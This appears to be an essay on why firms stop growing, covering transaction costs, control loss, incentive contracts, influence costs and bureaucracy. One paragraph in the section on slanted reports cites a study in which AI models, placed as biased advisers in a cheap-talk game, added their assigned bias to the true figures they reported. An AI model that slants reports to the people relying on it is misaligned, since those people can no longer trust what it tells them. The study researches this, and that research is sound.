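Invention should be a good test of pooled thinking, and by most measures large firms do badly at it. *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, by Clancy and Dyèvre, reviews the evidence. Firms that do research spend on it roughly in proportion to their sales, but larger firms get fewer patents per research dollar. Less interest in patents does not explain this, since 69% of firms with sales above $1 billion rated patents as important in one survey, compared with 24% of firms with sales below $10 million. In consumer goods, the largest firms introduce new products, relative to the number they already sell, at about half the rate of the smallest. After adjusting for how much customers value the new features, the rate is more than 80% lower. Large firms also do more to improve existing products, much as the large scientific teams studied by Wu,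 Wang and Evans mostly developed earlier work.

Small firms introduce far more new products per employee than large firms do when all employees are counted. *Product Innovations by Young and Small Firms* (2019), published by the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, reports 0.88 new products per employee in firms with about 15 workers, 0.053 in firms with about 375 and 0.021 in firms with about 1,000. That is roughly 13, 20 and 21 products per firm, a scaling exponent of about 0.1. Most of the extra workers in a larger firm presumably make and sell products rather than invent them, so the exponent is weak evidence about how well researchers work together.

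Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, argued that the fall in inventions per research dollar as firms grow can reflect an advantage of size. Clancy, in *Big firms have different incentives*, illustrates the idea with cars. An invention that saves $1 per car is worth $10,000 to a firm that sells ten thousand cars and $1 million to a firm that sells a million. The large firm will therefore pay for many expensive inventions as well as the cheapest ones, which are all the small firm will pay for. This lowers the large firm's number of inventions per dollar even if its researchers are just as good. The large firm also gains more from each invention because it uses it on more cars.

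Small firms tend to under-report research spending, which may also exaggerate the difference in patents per dollar. Marschke and co-authors therefore counted inventors instead of dollars in the pharmaceutical and semiconductor industries. Patents per dollar fell with firm size in both industries, but patents per inventor did not follow the same pattern. Given this result and Cohen and Klepper's argument, patents per dollar is a poor measure of what is lost when researchers work in a large organization.

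### Rising concentration and market power

Large firms account for a growing share of the American economy. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax records to track the share of the largest corporations from 1918 to 2018. The top 1% held 70% of corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018, and the share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Sales are less concentrated, but the top 1% increased its share from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

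The economist David Autor and four colleagues argued in 2020 that "superstar" firms explain the more recent part of the rise. They say technology and global competition shift sales towards the most productive firms in each industry, which need less labour for each dollar of sales. Clancy and Dyèvre also report that firms' labour use rises less than proportionately with sales. Amazon fits this description, with sales of about $480,000 per employee in 2025 compared with about $340,000 at Walmart, but its computing business depends more on expensive data centres than on a large workforce. A larger firm can have higher sales per employee because it has more equipment per worker, even if its workers cooperate no better.

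It can also rise because a firm has *market power*, the ability to keep prices well above costs without losing customers to competitors. A company that buys its main rival may raise prices and report higher sales per worker without producing more. Kwon and colleagues found that profits as a share of sales had no long-run trend over the century, which counts against market power as the main cause of rising concentration. In their working paper, they also report that concentration rose together with spending on research and information technology, and that output grew faster in the industries where concentration rose most, whereas a monopolist would normally restrict output. But profitability did rise slightly after the 1980s, the period that Autor and colleagues studied, and Kwon and colleagues do not claim to measure market power. They note that markups, the gap between price and cost, would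 be a better guide.

National figures can also make competition look weaker than it is. When a chain opens a shop in a new town, its national share rises, but the town's shoppers have one more place to go. Concentration can also rise without large firms growing faster than small ones. Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026) describes research in which large firms become more important as a country gets richer, both in the data and in a model where Gibrat's law holds throughout.

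The top 0.1% in the tax records is also a large group, about 5,800 of the 5.8 million corporations in 2010. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of a much smaller group, such as the top 20 firms, tend to find weaker trends. They cite the economist Lawrence White's view that being relatively large seems to help, but the advantages of giant size may be overblown.

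## Why one firm does not absorb the whole economy

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why a firm that can organize work more cheaply than a market does not keep buying its suppliers and rivals until it runs everything. He first explained that firms exist because markets are costly to use. A buyer has to find out what is on offer and at what price, then negotiate a contract. Economists now call the costs of finding, bargaining with and policing a trading partner *transaction costs*. An employer avoids many of them because a worker who signs one contract agrees to do, within limits, whatever the employer turns out to need.

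Coase argued that a firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize. In his account, the internal cost rises because managers become stretched and make more mistakes in assigning people and equipment. Some people would also rather head a small business than a department of a large one, so a large firm may have to pay them more. Coase expected managers to do worse as the firm's activities spread over more places, became less alike and faced more frequent price changes. He thought the telephone would enlarge firms by making distant branches easier to run, but he added in a footnote that it would shrink them if it reduced the cost of using markets even more. AI could likewise have either effect.

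Critics complained that a suitable choice of transaction costs can explain any arrangement after the fact. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, answered by predicting that firms will bring a transaction in-house when it depends on equipment that would be worth much less to anyone else. For example, American railways once owned both the outsized wagons that carried car parts and the racks that held the parts in place. Any carmaker could use the wagons, but each rack suited only one company. Problems arose over the racks, and the carmakers now own most of them. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, reports that researchers had run more than 800 tests of such predictions by 2006, with broadly favourable results. But these tests mostly concern whether a firm makes or buys what it needs, and a firm could choose correctly every time and still have no limit on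 its total size.

### Control lost between layers

In 1967 Williamson proposed a limit on firm size, drawing on an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. People redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the eighteenth drawing was recognizably a cat. Williamson argued that orders and reports are distorted in the same way as they pass through layers of management, and called the result *control loss*. The person at the top also has limited attention, and so knows less about each division as the firm adds more. Both effects would exist even if everyone wanted the same thing, so control loss is a coordination problem, though conflicting interests make it worse.

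van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out the model. Each manager has s subordinates, and a fraction α of a superior's intent survives each step down. A firm with n levels has N = s^(n−1) production workers at the bottom. If a worker who did exactly what the top wanted would produce one unit, useful output is

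Y = (αs)^(n−1) = N^(1 + ln α/ln s)

With s = 8 and α = 0.9, the scaling exponent is 1 − 0.105/2.079, or about 0.95. A firm with 4,096 production workers has four steps between top and bottom, and 66% of the work serves its purpose. A firm with 2.1 million, about as many people as Walmart employs, has seven steps, and 48% of the work serves its purpose. The larger firm still produces about 370 times as much.

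Control loss alone therefore sets no limit, since total output keeps rising as long as αs is above 1. The limit comes from the payroll. Workers earn the same wage however much of their effort goes astray, and the managers above them need paying too. Williamson assumed that pay rises by a factor b with each level. If P is the price of a unit, r its non-wage cost and w₀ a production worker's wage, the firm's net revenue is approximately

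(P − r)N^β − w₀N·s/(s − b)

Payroll grows in proportion to N and revenue grows more slowly, so beyond some size each new worker costs more than they bring in. Let m be the revenue from a fully effective worker, after non-wage costs, divided by the payroll cost per production worker, including managers' pay. The best size is then (βm)^(1/(1−β)). This is about 1,100 production workers at m = 1.5 and about 310,000 at m = 2. If m stays at 1.5 but α rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the best size is about 5 million. Because the result is so sensitive to m and α, the model can explain why firms have a size limit but is of little use for predicting that limit.

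Economists have also disputed whether the losses must compound. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that good monitoring could let a firm grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. That is true of a single chain of messages, but an executive can also visit the factory, read the accounts and talk to customers. They also make the much stronger claim that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. In eight of the ten simulation runs they report, control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions. Control did not collapse in an earlier version, where the quality of reports fell in proportion to the quality of the boss's requests. They thought this unrealistic and made the distortion grow faster, so the collapse depends heavily on that assumption.

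Companies have also found ways to reduce the load on senior executives. In the 1920s some large American firms replaced departments such as manufacturing and sales with divisions that each ran a whole line of business. Williamson, following the historian Alfred Chandler, says this *multidivisional form* freed senior executives from daily operations and left them time to plan and decide where to invest.

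### Why a merged firm cannot leave its parts alone

A more basic objection is that control loss has nothing to do with ownership. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, point out that a long chain of outside contractors would garble instructions just as a long chain of employees does. They also find Coase's argument that managers become overstretched unconvincing, because an owner can always hire another manager.

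Suppose that a carmaker buys a supplier and lets it run exactly as before, stepping in only when doing so would make the two businesses better off in total. The merged firm could then never do worse than the separate ones and would sometimes do better. Repeating the argument would put the entire economy under one owner. Williamson calls this policy *selective intervention* and argues that it fails because neither side can trust the other's promises:

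- The carmaker promises that the supplier's managers will keep the profits they earn. But it now controls the accounts, and can shift profit to itself by charging more for overheads or paying less for parts.
- The supplier's managers promise to look after machines that they no longer own. Neglect takes time to show and is hard to prove.
- The carmaker promises to intervene only when there is a joint gain, and to share that gain honestly. It is also the judge of whether there was one.

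Separate companies can take a broken promise to court, but divisions of the same company generally cannot. Williamson compares this problem to that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens' song. If he had told them to untie him in a real emergency, they could not have known whether an emergency he announced was real. Williamson's business example is General Motors, which made an unusual effort to preserve market-like incentives when it bought the computer-services company EDS. EDS objected to the internal prices GM proposed, and the companies changed the arrangement after long disputes.

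Firms therefore tend to rely on salaries and supervision instead of such incentives. Employees work less hard and lobby their superiors more, but the firm can change direction without renegotiating a contract. Williamson thinks this tradeoff is worthwhile only when two businesses depend heavily on each other.

Grossman and Hart explain why merging has a drawback even if it adds no bureaucracy. No contract can cover every situation, so someone has to decide what happens in the situations it leaves out. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the right to make those decisions. If a publisher's contract with a printer does not mention a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether there will be one. Buying the press gives the publisher that right and takes it away from the printer, who then has less reason to invest.

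Suppose a printer can spend $60,000 on an improvement worth $100,000 to a publisher, and the two will bargain over the proceeds afterwards. If the printer owns the press, she could earn $50,000 from the improvement by serving other customers. She will accept no less than that, and an even split of the other $50,000 brings her share to $75,000, so she invests. If the publisher owns the press, the printer cannot use the improvement to serve other customers. An even split of the $100,000 gives her $50,000, so she does not invest, and a $40,000 gain is lost. The same reasoning can favour a merger when the publisher's investment matters more.

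Grossman and Hart predict that it matters which firm buys the other, while Williamson predicts that it hardly matters, because both sets of managers end up on salaries. Williamson says manufacturing appears to fit his version, but he does not treat this as conclusive. In both theories the obstacle to merging is an agency cost. Firms whose managers all wanted the same thing could merge without that cost, though the merged firm would still suffer control loss.

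There is little direct evidence on intervention. Notes from Strategy Scholar's *More on Selective Intervention* describes a study of the hearing-aid maker Oticon, whose experiment with a very flat organization was hard to sustain partly because senior managers kept intervening. By contrast, a newer survey by the same researcher and colleagues of 528 units of a European financial company found that units carried out head office's strategy better where they saw head office intervene often. The survey covered only one company, though, and better execution does not show that the strategy was good.

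### How much one manager can handle

Lucas's *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978) explains firm size by differences in managers' talent, without assuming any conflict of interest. Each firm in the model has one manager, whose talent raises the output of every worker, but with diminishing returns as the firm grows. In a simple version, a manager of talent x with N workers produces xN^θ, where θ is below 1. If θ is 0.9, one manager with 10,000 workers produces 3,981x, while a hundred equally talented managers with 100 workers each produce 6,310x in total. The single manager would have to be 58% more talented than each of the hundred to match their combined output.

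Small differences in managers' talent can still produce large differences in firm size. At θ = 0.9, a manager who is 10% more able hires 2.6 times as many workers, given the same wages and prices. The economist Luis Garicano, who developed a later theory of hierarchy, notes that managers' earnings also rise more than proportionally with talent. He adds that Lucas's model is consistent with Gibrat's law only if the diminishing returns follow a power function like this one.

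The limit on firm size need not be the same in every country. Amodio and Poschke (2026), in *Firm Size Distribution*, report that large firms account for more than 80% of employment in high-income countries and less than 25% in low-income ones. *Economic Development According to Chandler* attributes part of the difference to education. In its extension of Lucas's model, owners can hire professionals to do administrative work, which brings the firm closer to constant returns, but poor countries have too few people qualified for that work. Rich countries also have better courts and banks, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

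Garicano's own theory, published in 2000, is about how firms divide up knowledge. Workers learn to solve common problems and refer the rest to a manager, who learns the rarer solutions and uses them to help many workers. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and refers a fifth of them, and each referral takes a quarter of a manager's day. One manager can then support 1/(0.2 × 0.25) = 20 workers. That number rises to 40 if either better communication halves the time per referral or a database lets workers solve half of the problems they used to refer.

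These two improvements change workers' jobs in opposite ways. When workers can easily ask for help, a firm can save on training and let managers make more of the decisions, but when workers can easily get the knowledge themselves, they can make more decisions on their own. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, by Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, reports this pattern among firms in the United States and seven European countries. Software that gave plant managers and workers better information was associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control, while data networks were associated with less autonomy.

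beSpacific's *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* summarizes research estimating that such hierarchies raise lawyers' productivity in American law firms by at least 30%. The estimate comes from a model fitted to lawyers' earnings, not from a direct comparison of firms with and without hierarchies.

### Planning a whole economy

A firm that absorbed the economy would also have to do without market prices. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally, because without a market in machines and materials it could not tell which production method was least wasteful. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers this explanation of the limits of firms to Williamson's. A company that bought every steelmaker would have no outside price for steel, so it would find it harder to know whether its own mills were worth running.

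Friedrich Hayek shifted the argument to knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is leaving half empty. No planning office could gather it all in time. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

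In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could imitate a market. The board would announce prices and tell factory managers to minimize their costs at those prices, then raise prices for goods in shortage and lower them for goods in surplus. Hayek objected that a board would adjust prices too slowly and too crudely, especially for goods made to order. He also doubted that managers would know their lowest possible cost without competitors trying to undercut them. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange argued that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. Faster calculation does not answer Hayek's main objection, which is that planners would struggle to get accurate figures to put into the equations.

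The Soviet Union came closest to running an economy as a single organization. Alec Nove estimated in *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983) that it made about 12 million distinct products, which planners handled in about 48,000 groups, averaging 250 products each. A factory could meet the target for a product group and still make the wrong things. When planners set targets for sheet steel in tonnes, mills made it too thick. Factories employed fixers (*tolkachi*) to obtain supplies that the plan had failed to deliver, often through barter or favours.

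The Soviet system partly worked. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Soviet output per head rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1928 to more than a third in 1973, then slipped to just under a third by 1989. The country also built nuclear weapons and put the first person into orbit, so a very large hierarchy can concentrate effort on a few goals even when it serves consumers badly. It is hard to say how much planning contributed to the gap in living standards, since the country started out poor, suffered enormous losses in the Second World War and spent heavily on its armed forces. Incentives were a problem as well as knowledge, because managers who expected higher targets the next year had good reason to hide what their factories could do.

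Defenders of planning reply that big companies do it every day. Coase cites a version of this argument from 1936, and Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski made it at length in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). They contrast Walmart with Sears, an American retailer that split itself into competing units after 2008 and went bankrupt in 2018. Sears was already in decline, but its units' quarrels over resources suggest that imitating a market inside a firm can be worse than planning. Coase answered that firms arise voluntarily where they organize production more efficiently than the market would, so competition leads to an "optimum" amount of planning. Walmart can also look up what other companies charge, and its customers can go elsewhere if it plans badly. Its success shows that a hierarchy of two million people can plan efficiently with market prices to guide it, a much easier task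 than Soviet planners faced.

Williamson thinks markets are good at changes that people can make separately, as Hayek's tin users did, while hierarchies are better when many people have to change together. For instance, when engineers alter an aircraft's wing, everyone working on the fuselage has to adjust.

### What happens when firms merge

Mergers test these theories fairly directly, because two organizations suddenly become one. *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers* (Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford, 2001) covers about 3,700 American mergers from 1973 to 1998. In the three days around the announcement, the combined value of the two companies rose by 1.8% on average. Shareholders of the company being bought gained 16%, while the buyer's shareholders roughly broke even. Investors evidently expected mergers to add a little value, though they may have expected it to come from higher prices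 for customers as much as from better work.

Blonigen and Pierce (2016) found in *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency* that mergers in American manufacturing raised markups substantially but had little detectable effect on the productivity of the plants. In Japanese cotton spinning around 1900, however, Braguinsky and colleagues (2015) found that mills became more productive and more profitable under new owners. The buyers were better at managing stocks and keeping machines busy, so the gains came from good managers taking over more mills, much as Lucas's model would suggest.

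Large companies seem to do worse than small ones when they buy other firms. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2004), in *Firm size and the gains from acquisitions*, looked at about 12,000 purchases by listed American companies. When a purchase was announced, shareholders of small buyers did about two percentage points better than shareholders of large buyers. Executives of large firms may overpay, which would hurt their shareholders but would not mean that the merged business works badly.

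According to *Diseconomies of Scale*, the advantages and disadvantages of size roughly cancel out, so size is only weakly related to performance. The merger results fit that view reasonably well.

As Coase's footnote allowed, information technology has not always shifted the balance in the same direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (1994), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, found that American industries that invested more in computers later had smaller firms, with the largest drop after two to three years. One likely reason is that computers made it easier to buy from outside suppliers. In newer data, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang (2023) found that heavier spending on information technology was associated with larger firms and more concentrated industries. A retailer can now write its stock-control software once and use it in every new shop, which favours chains. But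 large firms may also be more willing to spend on computers, so the newer result does not establish that the technology made them large.

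## Conflicting interests inside large organizations

A firm that buys its supplier also takes on the supplier's employees, who have aims of their own. Economists analyse such conflicts with the *principal-agent model*. In this model, a principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as a salesperson, but cannot see how hard the agent works and sees only a result that depends partly on luck.

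Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets out a simple version. The result is x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is luck, and the agent earns a fixed salary plus a share α of x. If he did not mind risk, the best share would be 1. He would keep everything he brought in and pay the firm a fixed fee, much as some taxi drivers rent their cabs. Most people do mind, and the best share is then

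α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of luck, and c″ is the rate at which extra effort becomes more burdensome.

Suppose that a salesperson working at full effort brings in $100,000, that this effort costs him the equivalent of $50,000, and that the cost rises with the square of effort. On full commission, his income would vary so much that he would pay $50,000 to avoid the risk, which leaves no net gain. At 50% commission, he works half as hard and brings in $50,000. Effort and risk then cost him $12,500 each, so the net gain is $25,000. This is the most that any commission rate can achieve, but it is only half of the $50,000 the two could gain if the employer could see his effort and pay for it directly.

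Better measures of performance reduce the loss. For example, comparing salespeople in the same market filters out the luck they share, but colleagues who compete for a bonus have less reason to help each other. Measurement tends to get harder as groups grow. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, showed that if an employer observes only a team's joint output, small teams can have more efficient contracts than large ones. They found that survey data on American workers were consistent with this.

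### Sharing the proceeds of a team

The problem is worse when the members of a team divide the proceeds among themselves. If N partners share equally, each gains only 1/N of the value of his extra effort. A partner in a firm of ten who has the same costs as the salesperson keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar he brings in and works a tenth as hard as he would alone. The ten together bring in $100,000, the same as one person working for himself. A thousand partners would also bring in $100,000, so the scaling exponent is zero.

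That result depends on how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. If the unpleasantness rises with the kth power of effort, total output grows as N^(1 − 1/(k − 1)), so the exponent is 0.5 at k = 3 and 0.9 at k = 11. Real partners also take pride in their work and notice when a colleague leaves early, neither of which is in the formula.

Unequal shares do not solve the problem. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no rule for sharing out the full proceeds can secure efficient effort when only total output is visible. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), explain why. Suppose one of ten partners slacks a little and revenue falls by $100. At the efficient level of effort, the last $100 of revenue takes about $100 worth of effort to produce, so slacking spares her about that much effort. To deter her, the rule must cut her pay by at least as much. Nobody knows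 who slacked, so the rule has to cut every partner's pay by about $100, or about $1,000 in total. But revenue has fallen by only $100, so a rule that always pays out all the revenue can cut total pay by only $100.

An outside owner can keep the revenue that isn't paid to workers. Suppose ten people can bring in $1 million at full effort, which costs each of them $50,000. If the owner promises each worker $60,000 when revenue reaches $1 million and nothing when it falls short, full effort is worthwhile for each worker as long as the others do the same, and the owner keeps $400,000. Holmström suggested that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships.

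Eswaran and Kotwal pointed out in 1984 that the owner in this scheme would profit from bribing a worker to slack, because if one worker does nothing, she keeps $900,000 and pays nobody. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that such contracts do not generally secure efficient effort from people who dislike risk. An outside owner may also be unnecessary if output has several measurable dimensions. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that an efficient rule for dividing the full proceeds usually exists in that case. Two dimensions are enough for a team of three or more people who each make one choice.

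### Jobs that are only partly measurable

Most employees receive fixed pay even where good measures of their output exist. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by noting that most jobs involve several tasks, which compete for the same hours. A school that pays teachers for test scores will get more test preparation and less of whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity or clear speech. If the neglected task is essential and cannot be measured, it may be best to offer no incentive for the measurable task, provided that people will do a reasonable amount of work without an incentive.

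Holmström gives two examples of what can happen when employers ignore this. Wells Fargo, an American bank, rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers and checked their figures daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts made the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

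Firms can reduce the problem by giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. They can also use rules, such as fixed hours or a ban on second jobs, to remove activities that compete for an employee's time. Holmström therefore sees much bureaucracy as a substitute for incentive pay. Studies of electronics companies in the 1980s fit this account. Independent sales agents worked entirely on commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while employed salespeople earned fixed wages and could not. Companies tended to employ their own salespeople where performance was hard to evaluate. The weak incentives in large firms may therefore be the best available response to poor measures of performance, but they still reduce effort.

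### Lobbying the boss

Once somebody has the authority to decide, other people will spend time trying to sway the decision. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), call the resulting losses *influence costs*. They include the time employees spend lobbying, the bad decisions that follow, and the cost of whatever the organization does to prevent both. A candidate for promotion, for example, may neglect her present job to collect qualifications for the next one. Her employer could promise to promote whoever performs best now, but employees know that it will want the best-qualified candidate when the vacancy comes up.

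Executives can't just ignore employees who lobby them, because the people with a stake in a decision often know the facts. Milgrom and Roberts illustrate the harm this lobbying can do with Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in 1980 and planned to run it independently. Houston paid large bonuses to key staff. A Tenneco executive insisted on the same standard of pay for everyone in the company, and within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees elsewhere in Tenneco envied the bonuses, but they allow that executives may simply have thought they could save money.

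Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, recommends limiting managers' discretion over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but little to the organization. For instance, an airline can let cabin crew choose routes in order of seniority, so that nobody gains by currying favor with the scheduler. The drawback of such rules is that the most senior person is not always the best for the job.

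### Slanted and vague reports

Holmström saw another form of influence in his first job, as a planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlström. Head office sent him to collect data from its 20 to 30 factories for a computer model to guide investment. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. He concluded that the data would never be reliable and recommended abandoning the project.

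Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased expert can credibly tell a decision-maker who cannot check. Suppose a department needs between 0 and 100 new staff, with every number equally likely, and only its head knows how many. She wants 5 more than would be best for the company. If the director believed her figures, the head would add 5. If the director learned to subtract 5, the head would add 10. No exact figure is therefore credible, and *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes that in this standard case an expert can convey full information only if the bias is zero.

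She can still credibly say that the need is small, medium or large. In the most informative equilibrium, "small" means 0 to 13, "medium" means 13 to 47 and "large" means 47 to 100, and the director provides the midpoint of the range: 7, 30 or 73. A head who needs 13 people wants 18, which is about equally far from 7 and 30, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. Each range is wider than the one below by four times her bias. If b is the bias as a fraction of the whole scale, the number of ranges is the largest N for which

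2bN(N − 1) < 1

With a bias of 1 person, she can distinguish seven ranges; with a bias of 12, only two; and with a bias of 25 or more, she can convey nothing. This loss adds to the control loss Williamson described, which occurs even if nobody wants to mislead.

People in laboratory versions of this game convey less information as interests diverge, but they often reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight AI models in the expert's position and found the same tendency. The models conveyed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. They usually reported the true number plus their bias, so a receiver could recover the true number by subtracting the bias. When the researchers told the reasoning models how many ranges to use, those models often gave a correct range, so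 a lack of ability doesn't fully explain their openness. The theory may therefore overstate how much information biased experts withhold, whether they are people or AI models.

### Supervisors who look away

Employers hire supervisors to get better information, but a supervisor may side with the people she supervises. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole analysed a hierarchy of an owner, a supervisor and a worker in which the supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it. Suppose a factory pays a machine operator as if his job were difficult, so he gains $500 a month when it is easy. An inspector who can prove the job is easy could cost him that money, so he would pay her up to $500 a month to keep quiet. The company would have to offer her $500 a month for the proof, as much as it could save by cutting his pay.

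However, bribes at work are often favours. If the operator's best favour is worth $300 to the inspector, a $300 bonus is enough to keep her honest, and the company saves $200. The company can also make collusion less tempting by rotating inspectors or by reducing what workers stand to lose from an honest report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes inspectors who check and then misreport from those who take a payment and never check.

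Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people check their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. These auditors came from outside the factories, but a foreman who depends on his workers' goodwill has a similar conflict of interest.

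Favouritism can also distort supervision without any bribe. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, studied managers on a British fruit farm. When paid fixed wages, the managers gave more help to workers they had social ties with, regardless of ability, and the farm's overall performance suffered. When the researchers introduced performance bonuses, managers helped the ablest workers instead. Incentive pay can therefore work well where a single number, such as the amount of fruit picked, measures most of what matters.

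### Government offices

Most government offices lack even that number. William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials want larger budgets because pay, prestige and power tend to come with them. In his model, a legislature knows what a bureau's services are worth but not what they cost. The bureau can therefore offer a package of services at a total price, and the legislature will accept if the package is worth at least that much.

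Suppose a city's first safety inspection is worth $100, each further one is worth $1 less than the one before, and every inspection costs $60. The city should stop at about 40, for a net gain of about $800. A budget-maximizing bureau would ask for $4,800 to carry out 80 inspections, which are worth about $4,800 in total, so the net gain disappears. When benefits fall steadily and the cost per unit is constant, such a bureau does twice as much as it should, unless the service is so cheap that the legislature would stop wanting more before that point.

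The evidence for Niskanen's theory that officials try to maximize their agencies' budgets is weak. Officials usually ask for more money, but Johnson and Libecap found in 1989 that the growth of American federal agencies had little effect on their employees' salaries, which civil-service rules largely set. Legislatures also hold hearings, hire auditors and compare agencies, so they seldom face a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Some officials have even worked to shrink their own agencies. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the agency that regulated American air fares in the late 1970s, campaigned for deregulation, and Congress abolished the agency a few years later. Niskanen conceded in 1991 that officials care more about the part of the budget they can spend as they like than about its total.

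The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often prefer autonomy to growth. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement because he feared it would corrupt his agents. Wilson thought an agency's behaviour depended more on whether managers could see what their staff did and what it achieved. He sorted agencies into four types on this basis, and the table gives an example or two of each.

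| | Managers can see the results | Managers cannot see the results |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can see the work | *Production*: collecting taxes, paying pensions | *Procedural*: an army in peacetime, safety inspection |
| Managers cannot see the work | *Craft*: an army at war, detective work | *Coping*: police patrols, schools, embassies |

In peacetime, army commanders can watch their soldiers drill but cannot find out whether the drill would win a war, so they tend to insist on correct procedure. In battle, they often lose sight of their troops but soon learn who is winning, and they rely on training and loyalty to keep soldiers fighting. A police sergeant cannot see patrol officers at work or tell whether they are the reason a street is quiet. Wilson observed that managers in such agencies tend to react to complaints and concentrate on whatever they can count, such as arrests. More staff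 would allow more patrols but would not make it easier for the sergeant to tell which ones were useful.

### How diversified companies share out their money

Researchers can measure some of these losses in companies that own several unrelated businesses, because head office decides how much each division can invest. Owen Lamont (1997) found that when the price of oil fell by about half in 1986, oil companies also cut investment in their other businesses, although cheaper oil had not harmed those businesses' prospects. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000) found that as divisions' prospects became more unequal, companies shifted investment towards the weaker divisions. One possible explanation, from Scharfstein and Stein (2000), is that managers of weak divisions give up little by spending their time on lobbying, and head office finds it easier to pay them off with bigger budgets than with cash.

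Investors seemed to consider diversification wasteful, but later studies weakened the evidence for this. Berger and Ofek (1995) estimated that diversified American companies were worth 13% to 15% less than the combined value of comparable single-business firms. Campa and Kedia (2002) showed that companies that diversified were already different from other companies before they did so. After accounting for this, the discount shrank and sometimes became a premium. Villalonga (2004) used data with more consistent definitions of each business and also found a premium.

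The evidence on investment is also disputable. Researchers usually judge a division's prospects from the stock-market value of other firms in its industry, and Whited (2001) found that errors in this measure could account for much of the apparent misallocation. Maksimovic and Phillips (2002) used data on individual factories and found that diversified companies mostly expanded where they were productive. Lamont's result is also hard to interpret, because the oil companies may have been spending too much on their other businesses before 1986. Diversified firms probably waste some money on internal politics, but 13% to 15% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

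### An experiment in Indian textile plants

A randomized experiment avoids the problem that badly run firms differ from well-run ones in other ways. Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues ran one in 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai with about 270 employees each (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). Consultants spent a month assessing 20 of the firms' plants. They then spent four more months in the 14 plants that belonged to randomly chosen firms, introducing up to 38 routine practices, such as recording the cause of every defect, maintaining looms on a schedule and tracking yarn stocks. The other six plants received only the assessment.

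Productivity in the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year relative to the comparison group, and defects fell by about 40%. Within three years, the firms that had received the extra help had opened more plants. About nine years after the experiment began, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the owners had too little time. They were still better managed and more productive than the comparison plants. Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few had spread between firms.

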